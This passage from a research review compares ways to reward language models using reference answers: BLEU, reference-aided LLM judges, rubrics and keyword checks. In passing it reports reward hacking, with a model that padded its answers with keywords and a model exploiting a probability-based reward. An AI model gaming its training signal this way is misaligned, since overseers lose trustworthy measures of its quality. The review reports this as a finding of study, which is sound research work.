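Two people also compared the two models' answers to 120 prompts. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the second 52.5%, including ties. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer 47.5% of the time, so if more than 5% of that person's verdicts were ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more of those comparisons than it won. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, although they didn't know which model had written which answer. The test rules out a large difference in quality, but it is too small to show that the models are equally good.

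Other researchers have had less success with BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B model on a different set of prompts. It averaged 31.6 over five benchmarks with BLEU, compared with 37.3 with a reward model and 36.3 with ordinary training. They picked their prompts at random, which could explain much of the conflict. In a smaller test by Chang and colleagues with 1,000 prompts, BLEU training reached 45.3 on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which is worse than no training.

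*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared the released BLEU-trained models with its own models, which were trained with a strong reward model. On Llama, the BLEU-trained models averaged 11.6 and the reward-model versions 24.0. On Qwen, the averages were 19.7 and 30.2. These gaps are weaker evidence against BLEU than they look, because the reward-model versions were also trained to reason before answering and used different training prompts.

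The source of the references also made a large difference. With 1,000 hard prompts, the original mixture of human and model references gave 45.3, Claude's references gave 42.4, and Gemini's gave 34.6, which was almost no improvement. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the training setup cut off the model's outputs at 512. BLEU's brevity penalty would then have lowered the score of nearly every candidate, good or bad.

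### Showing the reference to a judge

An LLM judge can use a reference without counting shared words. For example, it can identify "Councillors voted to keep the library open" as a paraphrase of the reference about the council and the library.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets with human preferences. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references.

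| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference, an earlier prompt | 72.3% |
| No reference, the researchers' own prompt | 73.7% |
| A reference, with little guidance (two earlier prompts) | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| A reference, with instructions to pick the more similar candidate | 77.7% |
| A reference, with instructions for using it | 79.1% |

Adding a reference to the prompt helped little by itself. The best version, RefEval, tells the judge to check each candidate's facts against the reference, compare how closely the candidates match it, and discourage content that isn't in the reference.

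Weak judges gained the most from references. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5 14B's fell by about a point. GPT-4o, judging with references it had written itself, went from 86.8% to 87.6%. References seem to work mainly by passing knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one. A team whose judge is already among the best has less to gain, unless people supply or correct the references.

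Shi and colleagues tested corrected references on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the editor revised only 23 references, all from cases GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its score could hardly have fallen.

References also raised the average agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of that increase is expected when every judge reads the same reference, and a mistaken reference would mislead them all in the same way, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence that references helped.

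The researchers then trained two models in two stages. First, each model learned to copy references by DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $40 to generate for 60,000 prompts. Next, it wrote five candidates per prompt, judged all ten pairs itself, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. The table shows win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, and Arena-Hard, which has more coding and mathematics.

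| Ranking signal in the second stage | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| The model as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model as judge, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| A trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

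Showing the judge a reference added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard across the two models, though Qwen's 2.3-point gain on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. With references, a small model judging its own outputs did about as well as a reward model trained on preference data. Even ROUGE achieved about 60% of the full gain on Arena-Hard, but little of it on AlpacaEval.

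Coding and mathematics benefited substantially, although BLEU is weak in mathematics because it matches text and can miss that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. A judge can recognise that they are equal.

A reference can also make a judge worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had to find sentences that contradicted a source article. Giving it a reference as well as the article raised the share of errors it caught from 84% to 93%, but also raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. The judge appeared to treat whatever was missing from the reference as an error, although an article supports many sentences that any one reference leaves out. The reference helped in question answering, where a short question usually has one answer. A judge given the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers)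 of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge given the relevant background text.

Some judges instead give the reference too little weight. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to follow them. This protects against a bad reference, but it defeats the purpose of providing one when the reference contains newer or more specialised information than the judge has.

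### Turning the reference into a checklist

A rubric derived from a reference keeps the reference's facts and drops its wording. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read each reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria, labelled by importance. A judge then decides whether a candidate meets each criterion, and the score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

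The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a specific pitfall. A short rubric for the library summary might read:

| Criterion | Weight | Candidate A (true) | Candidate B (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes clear that the library will stay open | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says that the council decided | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids saying that the closure won approval | 0.9 | Yes | No |
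| Score | | 1.00 | 0.27 |

ROUGE-1 gave these candidates 0.38 and 0.89, so the same reference now puts them in the right order.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7B model on about 3,500 medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. In one version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. This worked better than adding up scores for each rubric item using fixed weights.

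| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics worked about 4 points better when the model wrote them from the reference than when it wrote them without it, and about 4 points better than showing the reference to the judge directly. The test, HealthBench, favours rubrics because it also scores answers by rubric. A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), low-quality rubrics lowered one judge's accuracy from 50% to 40%, while high-quality ones raised it to 59%.

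Jiang and colleagues' own method goes further and removes the judge from the training loop. A language model lists the key points in each reference and picks keywords for each one, about 15% of the text in total. It also writes small programs that check features of style such as length and formatting. During training, the content score for each key point is

(length of the longest keyword sequence in the same order in both texts) ÷ (length of the longer keyword list)

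The final reward averages the content and style scores. These checks added under 1% to training time, compared with 8% for a reward model, and writing them for the whole project cost about $21.

Training the 7B model with the checks gave an average score of 39.8 over five benchmarks, 2.5 points more than training with the reward model and 2.6 more than training with a judge that used a checklist. Most of the lead over the reward model came from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether answers obey explicit constraints. On the other three benchmarks, the lead was 1.4 points or less. This suggests that training with the checks improves how precisely a model follows instructions more than it improves how well its answers are liked.

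Keyword matching can also repeat the mistakes of reference-based metrics. If the keywords for the library summary are "council", "rejected" and "library", the false candidate B matches two and the true candidate A matches one. The method is easy to exploit too. When the researchers counted keywords regardless of order, the smaller model learned to write very long answers that contained more of them, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

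### How far to trust these results

Model-written references still depend on human preferences, because developers trained the models that write them on such preferences. A team that uses BLEU to reward resemblance to Claude's answers is indirectly using human judgements that somebody else paid for. This helps teams with small budgets, since Claude's references cost Chang and colleagues less than half a cent each, far less than a human label. A developer trying to improve on the best existing model can't rely on this method, because nobody has a better model to write the references.

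The evidence from training also depends heavily on LLM judges. GPT models judged the chat benchmarks in all three projects that trained on references for general requests. In the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training scores and graded the results. Since LLM judges share preferences, a model that learns to write like GPT-4o or DeepSeek could win partly on style. The only human evidence for the trained models is 120 comparisons made by co-authors on Chang and colleagues' paper. Shi and colleagues did test their judges against human labels, so the claim that references make weak judges more accurate is better supported than the claim that references produce better generators.

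The older objection that a reference limits quality also applies, and *VCap* (2026) makes it for image captions. Reference quality mattered in Shi and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead of DeepSeek-V3, Llama's AlpacaEval score after both stages dropped from 73.1 to 44.4, though its Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

However, the limit applies to a model that matches its references perfectly, and training usually stops long before that. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with BLEU against references written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The trained model averaged 41.9 on their benchmarks, while the Llama model averaged 40.1. The difference is small, but it shows a model can outscore the source of its references.

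A judge can avoid the limit by assessing whether a response is better than the reference instead of how closely it matches it. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, used the estimated probability that a response would beat a fixed reference as the reward. The model showed signs of exploiting this reward after about 4,000 training samples, compared with 3,000 when it trained on the raw reward score. If the probability comes from a Bradley–Terry model, the reference can't change the order of the candidates for one input, because the same number is subtracted from every score. Converting the results to probabilities only compresses very high and very low scores. This may help reinforcement learning, but it would make no difference to a loss that uses only the order.

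RefEval's instructions leave less room for outputs that improve on the reference, since they tell the judge to discourage anything the reference doesn't contain. A team should drop that instruction once its model approaches the quality of the references, which it can check by having people compare the model's outputs with the references every few rounds. When people prefer the model's output about half the time, the team should find better references or stop using them.

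### Choosing a signal by task

The choice depends mostly on how many good answers a task allows and on whether the judge can check an answer without help. The recommendations for factual answers and summaries have the most direct support. The recommendations for reports and creative writing rest more on judgement, although *R2-Write* (2026) uses the arrangement suggested here for reports.

| Task | Ranking signal | Reference source | Check |
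|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and short factual answers | A program or judge that compares the final answer with the reference | A verified answer | Swap in some wrong references and see whether the judge follows them |
| Translation | A similarity metric such as chrF, combined with preference labels | Professional translators | Have people compare references with outputs in each language pair |
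| Summarisation | Preference labels, or a judge that reads the source text | None | Count invented facts against the source text |
| General requests, with a weak judge | The judge with a reference and instructions for using it | A strong model, writing at the desired length | Compare the judge's agreement rate with and without the reference, and with the length rule |
| General requests, with a strong judge or reward model | The judge or reward model alone | None, unless a trial shows a gain | Have people compare new outputs with the previous model's |
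| Specialist advice | A rubric derived from the reference | An expert, or a strong model with an expert's corrections | Have experts read a sample of rubrics and compare outputs at several points in training |
| Long reports | Comparison with a reference report | The best of several strong models' reports | Check the report's claims against the supplied documents |
| Creative writing | Preference labels | None | Have people compare outputs, and measure how much the outputs vary |
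| Any task without one verifiable answer where people already prefer the model's outputs to the references | Preference labels | None | Repeat the comparison if better references become available |
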